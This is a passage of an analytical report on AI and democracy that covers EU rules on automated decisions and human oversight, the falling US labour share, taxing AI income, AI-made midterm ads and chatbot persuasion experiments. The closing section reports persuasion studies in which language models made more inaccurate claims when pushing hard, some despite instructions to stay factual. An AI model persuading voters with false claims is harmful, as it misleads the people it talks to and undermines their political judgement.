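European law has responded to automated decisions mainly by guaranteeing human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for consent, contracts, and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for welfare, because a government that wants to automate benefit decisions can also ask parliament to authorise them.

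The word "solely" also leaves a loophole, since an office could employ someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it. The high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The European Commission's *AI Act* says that it can be impossible to find out why an AI system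 made a decision, and that this could hide unfair treatment, for example when someone applies for public benefits.

The Act also aims to promote "human-centric" AI, but does not define the term. The expert group whose guidelines influenced the Act gave the term several meanings: AI should serve people's welfare, respect their rights and dignity, and leave them in control. These meanings overlap with this report's three senses of "human-centred", and an AI system could meet some of them without the others.

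Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the Act, because one of the Act's explanatory opening paragraphs, called recitals, excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The older GDPR covers such systems, so it would have been more useful for a scheme like Robodebt.

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states best known for its human rights court, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires governments to provide effective safeguards, and enough information to contest a decision, when AI significantly affects human rights. It does not create a general right to a human decision, although its explanatory report mentions human review as a possible safeguard. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and to take effect it needed five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members.

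The most relevant part of the AI Act, its duties for high-risk systems, is not yet enforceable. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to begin. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) give the new dates.

| Duty in EU law | Position in December 2026 |
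| --- | --- |
| Limits on solely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Has applied since May 2018 |
| Bans on practices such as social scoring (AI Act) | Have applied since 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (AI Act) | Has applied since 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in areas such as benefits, hiring and courts (AI Act, Article 14) | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
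| Human oversight of high-risk AI in products such as medical devices (AI Act, Article 14) | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |

AI systems already in use before these dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply. Officially, the rules were delayed because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes mostly cosmetic and said that the EU had only given itself more time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, but people whose benefits depend on one might instead object to waiting until the end of 2027 for the Act's main protection.

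The GDPR may change too. EU governments agreed a negotiating position on amendments in October, but talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament agrees its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). For now, the existing Article 22 still applies.

### Do human overseers catch mistakes?

All these guarantees depend on a person noticing when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have doubted for decades that people reliably do. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with the help of a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 40 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed about 3 per cent of such events. Most students with the aid also followed its instructions when the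 other instruments showed they were wrong. The students had little at stake, but the researchers had told them that the aid could fail and that the instruments could not.

From 2014, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, found that clerks lacked the time to question the software and feared that their superiors would object, so the low rate may not mean that the software was nearly always right.

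Other studies are more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested more than 2,800 people in the Netherlands, including 1,345 civil servants, and found that they were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants, tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal, did not show this bias. Perhaps the scandal had made them more careful, in which case the effect may fade.

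In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave child-welfare workers wrong risk scores for some of the families reported to a hotline. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. This is better evidence than a laboratory task because the workers were making real decisions. Unlike the Dutch officials, they also had their own information about the family, from the call and from county records.

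*Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight* (Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica, 2026) cites mixed evidence on human oversight and concludes that it can work when people understand how the output relates to the real world, have enough power to act, and remain aware of their decisions. But the paper also claims that human oversight is technically impossible, because the overseer's screen shows a picture made for human eyes and not the numbers that the system works with. That claim goes too far, since the workers in Allegheny County didn't need to see inside the model to doubt it.

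In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He thought the policies could do harm by making a bad system look safe and by shifting blame from the agency that chose it to the clerk who used it. He wanted agencies to show that a system is suitable, and that oversight of it works, before they adopt it.

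Robodebt supports him on this, because the error was in the general rule, while each tribunal member saw only one case at a time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended an audit body for automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms behind them, and a clear route to review for each person affected. In March 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney called for stronger regulation of automated government decisions in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

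### Dignity and the unexplained debt

Dignity is another reason, besides accuracy, to want a human decision. Maria Randazzo, a legal scholar at Charles Darwin University in Australia, argued in 2025 that present law fails to protect human dignity, the worth people have in themselves and not merely as a means to someone else's ends. Many AI systems reach their results in ways nobody can trace, so a person may be unable to tell whether a system has violated her rights, let alone prove it in court. Rights to privacy or equal treatment therefore protect her less than they appear to. Randazzo preferred the EU's human-centred approach to the market-centred approach of the United States and the state-centred approach of China, but thought that even the EU's would fall short without a worldwide commitment to dignity.

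Robodebt treated its victims without dignity. The Royal Commission wrote that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". The department could easily have explained the calculation but did not, so the cause was not technical opacity. Australian law also forbade the scheme, but it took four years to get that law enforced. Randazzo's argument applies better to the Dutch risk model, because even the officials using it could not explain its results. For a scheme like Robodebt, a duty to print the calculation on every debt notice might have protected people's dignity more than a new right to dignity.

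### Are officials better than machines?

In the abstract of *Humans as a Legal Technology?* (Universiteit Leiden, 2026), Ida Koivisto, a Finnish scholar of public law, objects that lawmakers assume human officials are superior but seldom argue for it. She calls this assumption "naïve human exceptionalism". European law gives people a right to avoid some automated decisions but no right to avoid a human one, although officials can be tired, hungry or prejudiced. It also requires very little of the humans it relies on. An official once had authority because of her training and her post, whereas the new overseer seems to have it mainly because she is not a machine. Yet under Article 14 she is supposed to understand, monitor and correct a system that may be too complicated for anyone to follow.

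Koivisto is right that the claim that officials decide better than machines needs evidence, especially since language models have applied legal rules more consistently than judges in some experiments. But she somewhat understates how much the law already restrains officials. They must follow rules of procedure, people can appeal against their decisions, and their departments can discipline them. The AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, although this duty has been delayed until 2027.

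Another reason to be more careful with machines, even if they make fewer mistakes, is that a faulty rule in software affects everyone it is applied to at once. A prejudiced clerk harms only the people who come to her desk, and a colleague may decide differently. The Australian department's computers sent out more false demands than all the careless officials it could have hired would have sent.

Finland allows its public authorities to automate only decisions that need no case-by-case discretion. This rule doesn't assume that people generally make better decisions than machines, and it leaves people the cases where rules are vague or circumstances unusual. But somebody has to decide which cases those are. Robodebt's income averaging looked like plain arithmetic, and it was easy to overlook the judgement it required about whether a yearly total was good enough evidence of a fortnight's earnings.

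### Law built around "the human"

A different criticism is that the EU's approach misdescribes how decisions are made. Krištofík (2026), in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it is built on the idea of a free, rational person on one side and a machine on the other. In practice they shape each other. A clerk sees the file the software selected, in the order and format its designers chose, while the software has learned from earlier clerks' decisions. Krištofík wants the law to treat AI as part of a network of people, machines and surroundings. He says this would better protect both human values and the environment.

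This description fits Robodebt fairly well. The false debts came from employers' yearly totals, a matching program, a budget target, a letter without a phone number and a minister's approval. A law that applied only to the moment when a human or a machine "decided" would not have covered most of these causes.

Koivisto adds a political point that Krištofík's network could also obscure. When the law divides the world into humans and technology, it puts the welfare recipient and the government official on the same side. But the recipient's real problem was the power of the government, which wanted her money and could take it from her tax refund. Australian officials and ministers chose averaging, ignored legal advice and defended the results, so "humans in control" would have described the scheme accurately.

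The main reply to Krištofík is that a law has to assign liability as well as describe how a system works. A woman with a false debt needs to know whom to sue, and a court needs someone it can order to pay. That party is harder to identify if responsibility belongs to a network. Legislators can accept much of his account without giving up the distinction between people and machines. They could regulate the data, the software and the letters as one system, as the Royal Commission's recommendations partly do, and still make a named department liable for all of it.

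## Work, wages and taxes: the falling share of US income paid to workers

Taxes on people with jobs fund much of what welfare offices pay out. If AI did most of their work, the government would need other revenue and the workers would need another income. Some people see the start of this in recent US figures. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total that workers, businesses, landlords and lenders earn from production in the country. This year will probably be the first since 1929 in which employees receive less than half, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*.

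Total US income was growing fast. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles these accounts, reported in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that gross domestic income rose at an annual rate of 4.4 per cent after inflation.

### Why one measure gives 50 per cent and another 60

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that workers' share of US income (the labour share) had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. They took this as a sign that the economy still runs mainly on human work. Their figure differs from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's largely because statisticians disagree about how to count the income of self-employed people.

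BEA's figure covers only what employers pay their employees. It leaves out the earnings of a self-employed plumber, even though she does the same work as a plumber on a company's payroll. If a country has an income of 100, of which employees receive 52 and the self-employed receive 10, BEA's method puts labour's share at 52 per cent. The share rises to almost 59 per cent if statisticians treat two-thirds of the self-employed income as pay for work and the rest as a return on assets such as vans and shops.

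The comparison with 1929 is also misleading because far more Americans then worked for themselves as farmers and shopkeepers. Employees' low share of income therefore did not mean that owners of capital received all the rest.

Two other measures include the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector, as *Productivity and Costs* (2026) explains. Its usual measure leaves out farms, government and non-profit organisations. The Penn World Table, an academic database that Kulveit and colleagues relied on, covers the whole economy and includes an estimate of self-employed people's income from work. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes its US figures in FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* (2026).

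| Measure | Treatment of the self-employed | Earlier level | Latest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEA: employees' share of gross domestic income | Leaves out their income | 58.4% in 1970 | 49.6% in third quarter of 2026 |
| BLS: labour share in non-farm business | Assumes they earn employees' hourly pay | About 63% in the late twentieth century | 53.0% in third quarter of 2026 |
| Penn World Table: labour share of GDP | Includes an estimate of their pay | 64.9% in 1970 | 56.8% in 2023 |

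All three have fallen. Kulveit and colleagues used an edition of the Penn World Table that ended in 2019, when the share was still close to 60 per cent. Even then, "stable for over a century" was overstated, because the series begins only in 1950 and had already fallen several points from its peak.

Some of the fall comes from accounting. Many partners in law firms and hedge funds earn a share of profits, which BEA does not count as pay. Wear and tear also takes a larger part of income when companies buy computers and software, which do not last long. In Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*, the economist Ray Perryman cites an estimate that nearly 17 cents of each dollar of income now goes on replacing worn-out equipment and about 10 cents on taxes. But accounting does not explain all of the fall, because even after he removes both,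 the share going to profits, interest and rent has risen from about 17 per cent in 2000 to 22.6 per cent.

Labour's share can also fall while pay rises. If an economy grows from 100 to 130 while wages rise from 60 to 65, labour's share drops from 60 to 50 per cent even though workers earn more. Tabarrok warned against assuming that a lower share means a transfer from labour to capital in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (2026). In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay and benefits rose 1.0 per cent after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.1 per cent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Workers gained about half as much as they would have if pay had kept up with output. These are averages, and the labour share includes chief executives' salaries, so a typical worker may have done worse.

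The share of income paid to workers matters more for disempowerment than their level of pay, because workers can become richer and still lose influence to their employers.

### Causes older than AI

BEA's figure had dropped from 58.4 per cent in 1970 to 51.7 per cent by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025). About three-quarters of the fall since 1970 happened before generative AI was in general use. Economists attribute the fall to a mixture of cheaper computers, competition from countries such as China, weaker trade unions, lower taxes on capital, and the growth of very profitable companies that employ few people.

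Workers' share of income recently fell by about two points in less than four years, but it has fallen faster before. It fell by 3.1 points between 2001 and 2006, and by 3 points between 2008 and 2012. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared these periods in Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026). They concluded that the decline since the pandemic resembles earlier ones, and that it came from declines within industries rather than from business moving to industries that need few workers.

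That finding doesn't rule out AI as a cause. If law firms replaced junior lawyers with software, that would also lower the labour share within an industry. The industry comparison ends in 2024, before some of the sharpest falls. The BLS measure was 53.6 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8 per cent in the second, its lowest level since the series began in 1947.

The details of that second quarter are a better clue. If companies were producing the same goods with many fewer workers, output per hour should have jumped, but it rose at an annual rate of only 1.4 per cent in BLS's first estimate. Labour costs per unit of output rose at a rate of 1.3 per cent, while the prices businesses received rose at 7 per cent. That gap accounts for almost the whole drop in labour's share that quarter. Companies charged more without passing the increase on in wages, and they could have done that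 without any AI.

Productivity growth has averaged a little over 2 per cent a year since late 2019, faster than in the 2010s and about the same as the average since 1947. The *q2 productivity and costs release* (2026) from Indeed Hiring Lab lists three possible reasons why output has recently grown faster than hours worked: early effects of AI, efficiency gains and a better allocation of existing workers.

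AI may also have lowered the labour share by making some companies extremely profitable. Corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2 per cent of domestic income in the third quarter, up from an average of 9 per cent in the year before the pandemic. Technology companies now earn about 30 per cent of the profits of the large firms in the S&P 500 index, up from less than 20 per cent before the pandemic. Much of that profit comes from building AI, which requires few workers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about six times as much profit as the retailer Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. A chip company can therefore reduce labour's share of national income by selling expensive chips, even if the AI running on them has not yet replaced any workers.

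### Jobs exposed to AI

American employers have almost stopped adding jobs. In the year to mid-2026 the economy grew by 2.2 per cent and employment by 0.3 per cent, according to *Jobless Growth* (Roberts, 2026), an analysis for investors. The economy also grew with little hiring after the financial crisis, but unemployment was 9.1 per cent in 2011, compared with 4.2 per cent in September 2026. The labour force had shrunk by about a million people in a year, partly because older Americans were retiring. One research group also estimates that there are at least 1.1 million fewer foreign-born workers than in January 2025, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%*. Employers hire less when there are fewer people to hire, so the national totals are poor evidence that AI is destroying jobs.

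In a paper published in August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company. They found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. There was no such decline among older workers in the same occupations. The researchers compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year for one company would not explain the result. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and both may have hurt beginners most.

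Other researchers found little or no effect. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to their tax and employment records. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent on earnings or hours, although many workers used chatbots and said these saved them time. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but some signs that employers were hiring fewer young people for those workers' occupations.

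These results are compatible. A firm that needs fewer beginners will usually stop hiring before it dismisses anyone, and a graduate who is never hired is not recorded as having lost a job. Most of the data also predate agents that can complete a day's work alone. In the Census Bureau's business survey, fewer than 4 per cent of American firms used AI in autumn 2023 and about 10 per cent did two years later. Even a very powerful technology could not have changed the national labour share much when so few firms used it.

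AI has probably reduced some young people's chances of a first job and raised technology companies' profits, but there is no good evidence that replacing workers with AI has caused much of the fall in labour's share of income. Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs vary widely. Goldman Sachs analysts think AI could displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs as it spreads, but also expect it to create new ones. The technology investor Vinod Khosla, quoted by Martin Wolf in The Irish Times, is "certain" that AI will do 80 per cent of the valuable work in 80 per cent of jobs.

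### Technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them

Past forecasts of mass unemployment were wrong because new machines usually made workers more valuable. In 2017, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined when this might stop. They distinguished technology that makes an hour of human work more productive from "worker-replacing" technology, which does the work itself.

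A good electronic dictionary helps a translator finish more pages a day, so her employer earns more from each hour she works and can afford to pay her more. But if the employer can rent software that translates as well as she does for $2 an hour, nobody will pay her more than about $2 an hour for the same job. To earn more, she would have to find work that the software cannot do, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will leave very little of it.

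In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's models, output depends on capital, such as buildings and equipment, and on labour, which humans and machines can supply interchangeably. Adding machine labour at first has the same effect as adding a large number of workers. Wages fall because labour is more plentiful, and the owners of capital earn more. Investors respond to the high returns by building more offices and factories, which raises demand for labour, so wages can eventually recover. Workers' share of income does not recover, because nearly all further growth goes to the machines' owners.

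Workers may even become poorer in absolute terms while the country grows much richer. If machines also require resources in fixed supply, such as land, the price of those resources rises as the machine economy grows, and wages that only hold steady buy less and less.

Total income rises in both versions, so the winners could compensate the losers and still be ahead. Korinek and Stiglitz thought worker-replacing technology could make everyone better off with the right redistribution. Without it, they thought workers might well resist the technology, and would have good reason to.

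This distinction is harder to draw in a real workplace than in a model. The same program may help a senior programmer finish a project alone and replace the two juniors she used to supervise. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI as both synthetic labour and a skill that makes people who know how to use it more productive. This fits the payroll study, which found that young workers lost jobs mainly in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them, and much less where people used it to learn or to improve their own work.

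### A state that no longer lives on wages

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that American taxes took between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent of income from labour, but only about 5 per cent of income from equipment and software. If income moves from workers to the owners of AI, tax revenue will fall unless the rates change.

Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to labour and 40 to capital. The government taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, so it collects 18 + 6 = 24. If labour's share then falls to 10 and total income stays the same, it collects 3 + 13.5 = 16.5, almost a third less. To get back to 24, it needs 21 from capital income of 90, which requires a rate of about 23.3 per cent.

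A labour share of 10% is extreme. If pay fell in line with the work that Khosla expects AI to take, the share would be about 22%. Even at 10%, the government could pay for its existing services with a capital tax lower than the tax it already charges on wages.

Most of the population has also lost its income. Workers' take-home pay has fallen from 42 to 7. To replace the missing 35 as well as pay for services, the government would need a capital tax rate of about 62 per cent, which owners would resist much harder. The required rate falls steeply if AI also makes the country richer. If total income doubles, a rate of 25.6 per cent would pay for the old services and restore the old take-home pay.

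| | At the start | Labour's share is 10% | Labour's share is 10% and income has doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour income | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Capital income | 40 | 90 | 180 |
| Revenue at the old tax rates | 24 | 16.5 | 33 |
| Capital rate that raises 24 | 15% | 23.3% | 10% |
| Capital rate that also replaces lost take-home pay | 15% | 62.2% | 25.6% |

The table leaves out a good deal. Many workers own shares through their pensions, so they would need less help, but owners may move their profits abroad or invest less when the tax rate rises. Still, in theory, a rich country with highly productive AI can afford to look after its people.

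It is less clear who would have the power to set the rate. Kulveit and colleagues argued that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens a say. A government that depends on taxes from wages has to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably willing to work, whereas one that depends on taxes from five AI companies has to keep those companies happy instead. The need for people's taxes is therefore another source of implicit alignment, alongside the need for their labour.

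Political influence does not follow tax payments so closely today. The richest 1 per cent of American taxpayers pay about 40 per cent of federal income tax, yet everyone else still votes and Congress still passes laws that benefit them. As labour's share of income fell after 2000, Congress added prescription drugs to older people's health insurance in 2003 and extended health insurance to millions of others in 2010. But in 2025 it made large cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. This mixed record is also only a weak test of the argument, because the government and the richest taxpayers still needed nearly everyone else to work.

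### What oil did to democracies and dictatorships

Oil states come closest to governing without their citizens' taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, region and religion. He found some evidence for three explanations: oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for police and soldiers, and it makes a country rich without moving people into the skilled jobs that help them organise and demand a say. The third is the most relevant to AI, which might remove such jobs from countries that already have them.

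Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They argued that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark shows little about the effect of oil, because the two countries differed in so many other ways before oil production began. They instead followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. In general, the countries did not, and in some tests they became slightly more democratic.

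Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 by dividing Haber and Menaldo's data at about the 1970s. They found no harm to democracy from oil before then and clear harm afterwards. Until that decade, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil does political damage mainly when a government can spend the revenue without asking anyone. The analogy would then apply most closely to a state that owned its AI companies or controlled their income. If the companies kept the money, the danger would be their influence over the state.

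Most of this evidence concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. Norway, a democracy before it found oil, takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits and puts the government's oil income into a fund worth about US$2 trillion in late 2025. By convention, the government spends only the expected return, roughly 3 per cent of the fund a year. Norwegians have kept control of a huge income that very few of them work to produce. Venezuela was also a democracy, from 1958, but its oil revenue later helped Hugo Chávez weaken its courts and legislature.

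Norway's success with oil may be hard to repeat with AI. An oil company cannot avoid Norway's 78 per cent tax rate by moving the oil fields abroad, but an AI company can serve Norwegian customers from another country and report the profit in a third. Oil production also still needs workers, who have some power even in a dictatorship. In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's exports and helped to bring down the shah. If AI systems ran the rigs as well as the offices, a government would not face that kind of strike.

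### Proposals to tax or share the income

The simplest proposal is a tax on machines that replace people. Bill Gates suggested one in 2017, and the Democratic staff of a Senate committee, under Senator Bernie Sanders, proposed a "robot tax" on large corporations in October 2025. Deciding what to tax is difficult. A program that reads X-rays may replace one radiologist and let another treat twice as many patients, and a tax on the program discourages both uses. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles calculated that a robot tax makes sense only while workers who are too old to change occupation are still working, and that the best rate afterwards is zero. To stop companies from automating merely to save tax, Acemoglu and his co-authors favoured taxing labour less and equipment more, which does not require defining a robot.

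Korinek and Lee Lockwood have proposed relying more on consumption taxes as labour's share of income falls. A country can tax what its residents buy wherever the seller is based, so it matters less if companies move their profits abroad. But these taxes take a larger part of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, unless the government gives some of the money back. They also miss profits that AI companies spend on more computers rather than on things people consume. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledged this, and thought governments might eventually have to tax AI systems' own use of resources.

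Other proposals would give people part-ownership of companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2021 that large companies should give shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value each year to a national fund, which would pay every adult citizen a dividend. Anthropic's list of policy ideas in October 2025 included a public fund with stakes in AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in looking generous before any such law exists. A government that owned a large part of the AI industry would lose money whenever it regulated the industry strictly. Giving the shares directly to citizens would avoid this, but when Russia distributed vouchers for state companies in the early 1990s, many people sold theirs for very little and a few buyers became extremely rich.

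Wolf argued that a good part of the new income and wealth must be shared if democracy is to survive. Jason Draho of the bank UBS expects politics to "push back" if workers' share keeps falling sharply, which would limit the fall. Both have reason to worry, because governments have recently withdrawn or weakened taxes on technology companies even though many of their voters wanted those companies to pay more. In June 2025, Canada was about to collect a 3 per cent tax on the revenue of large digital companies. President Trump broke off trade talks because of it, and Canada withdrew the tax the day before the first payments were due. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals, but in January 2026 they exempted American groups from its main rules. Within the United States, more than thirty states offer tax exemptions to attract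 data centres.

Alaska has shared its oil income with residents since 1982. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976, before the main pipeline opened, to put part of the oil revenue into a permanent fund whose capital the legislature cannot spend. The annual dividend to each resident had no such protection. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, so it had little other revenue when oil prices fell. In 2016 the governor halved the dividend to about $1,000. Residents sued, and the state's supreme court ruled that the constitution did not guarantee them the money. The fund's capital is still there, and state politicians argue every year about how much of its earnings residents will get.

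## Elections: AI persuasion and the US midterms of 2026

Alaskans voted to create their oil fund, and voters may one day have to decide how to share the income from AI. If their work loses its value, voting will be one of the few forms of influence they have left.

Elections depend on voters forming their own views, though voters have always listened to relatives, newspapers and party workers. They also depend on most public speech coming from people, because voters and politicians judge public opinion partly from letters, petitions and online comments. Voters also need to be able to tell who is speaking, because a claim about a candidate's record deserves a different degree of trust depending on whether it comes from the candidate, her opponent or a foreign government.

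These assumptions have never been fully true. Companies paid for fake grassroots campaigns long before AI. But AI could weaken all three assumptions at once, through persuasive chatbots, accounts that pose as citizens, and videos of candidates saying things they never said.

### AI ads in the midterms

Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads before the elections of 3 November 2026, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and about 90 per cent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The estimate is from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. The group's first count, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), was $19.7 million by late May.

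The true total is probably higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers find AI ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for suspicious images. These methods will miss a well-made artificial background, but the researchers also include ads that AI made only in part. *The Midterm Campaigns' Closing Arguments* (thinkbigpicture, 2026) reports that one tracking firm expected all political advertising to cost $11.6 billion in this election cycle. Spending on the AI ads that researchers could identify was less than 2 per cent of that.

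Some campaigns used AI as a cheap replacement for stock footage of scenes such as a handshake. An ad maker quoted in IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000. Other ads were obvious satire. One from a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan showed his Democratic opponent hiding in a Trojan horse with Bernie Sanders, under a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM".

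Realistic deepfakes, which show real people doing or saying things they did not, are more worrying. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made a video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out his old social media posts. The posts were real, but the video also showed him admiring them with the words "So true. So true", as The Express Tribune (2026) reported. A viewer who found the posts might conclude that the whole video was genuine. Talarico ended his own ads with the words "Made by humans, not A.I."

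More than 70 per cent of the 220 AI-made ads that the Wesleyan researchers had found by 11 October carried no disclosure that AI was used, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

### Did the ads change votes?

There is no good evidence that AI ads swayed voters in the 2026 midterms. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that strategists from both parties told NPR the ads had not been decisive or memorable. A Texan programmer remembered only thinking that the ads he saw were "so clearly fake". Ken Paxton's campaign and supporters made several deepfakes of his opponent, Talarico, but Paxton lost.

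These defeats don't show that the ads failed, because Paxton might have lost by more without them. He had also won his party's primary, in which an ad supporting him showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. To measure the ads' effect, researchers would need to show them only in randomly chosen districts, and campaigns rarely agree to that. Researchers usually estimate that political advertising of any kind shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

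A New York University study, summarised in UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026), suggested that political ads made partly with AI are probably better at raising money and mobilising supporters than at changing anyone's choice of candidate. The AI industry also influenced the campaign in a more traditional way, through political action committees that had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July, according to WYSU (2026). Kulveit and colleagues expected this kind of spending from companies that profit from automation.

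### What happens when people argue with a chatbot

Unlike an ad, which gives every viewer the same message, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

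On average, the models moved people 9.4 points towards the position they argued for. Someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees, only less strongly, so this does not mean that 9 in 100 people changed sides. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who started out opposed by 26.5.

Facts persuaded people better than stories or moral appeals. Conversations were most persuasive when the model packed them with checkable claims, but a larger share of those claims were wrong. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model runs short of true claims when it has to make many quickly.

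Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change. In an experiment led by Hause Lin before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the model moved their opinions by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the model that supported her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). In Massachusetts, the effect on opinions about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs was more than 10 points, probably because fewer people had firm views about it.

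Lin's team also ran experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Across countries and models, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to stick to the facts.

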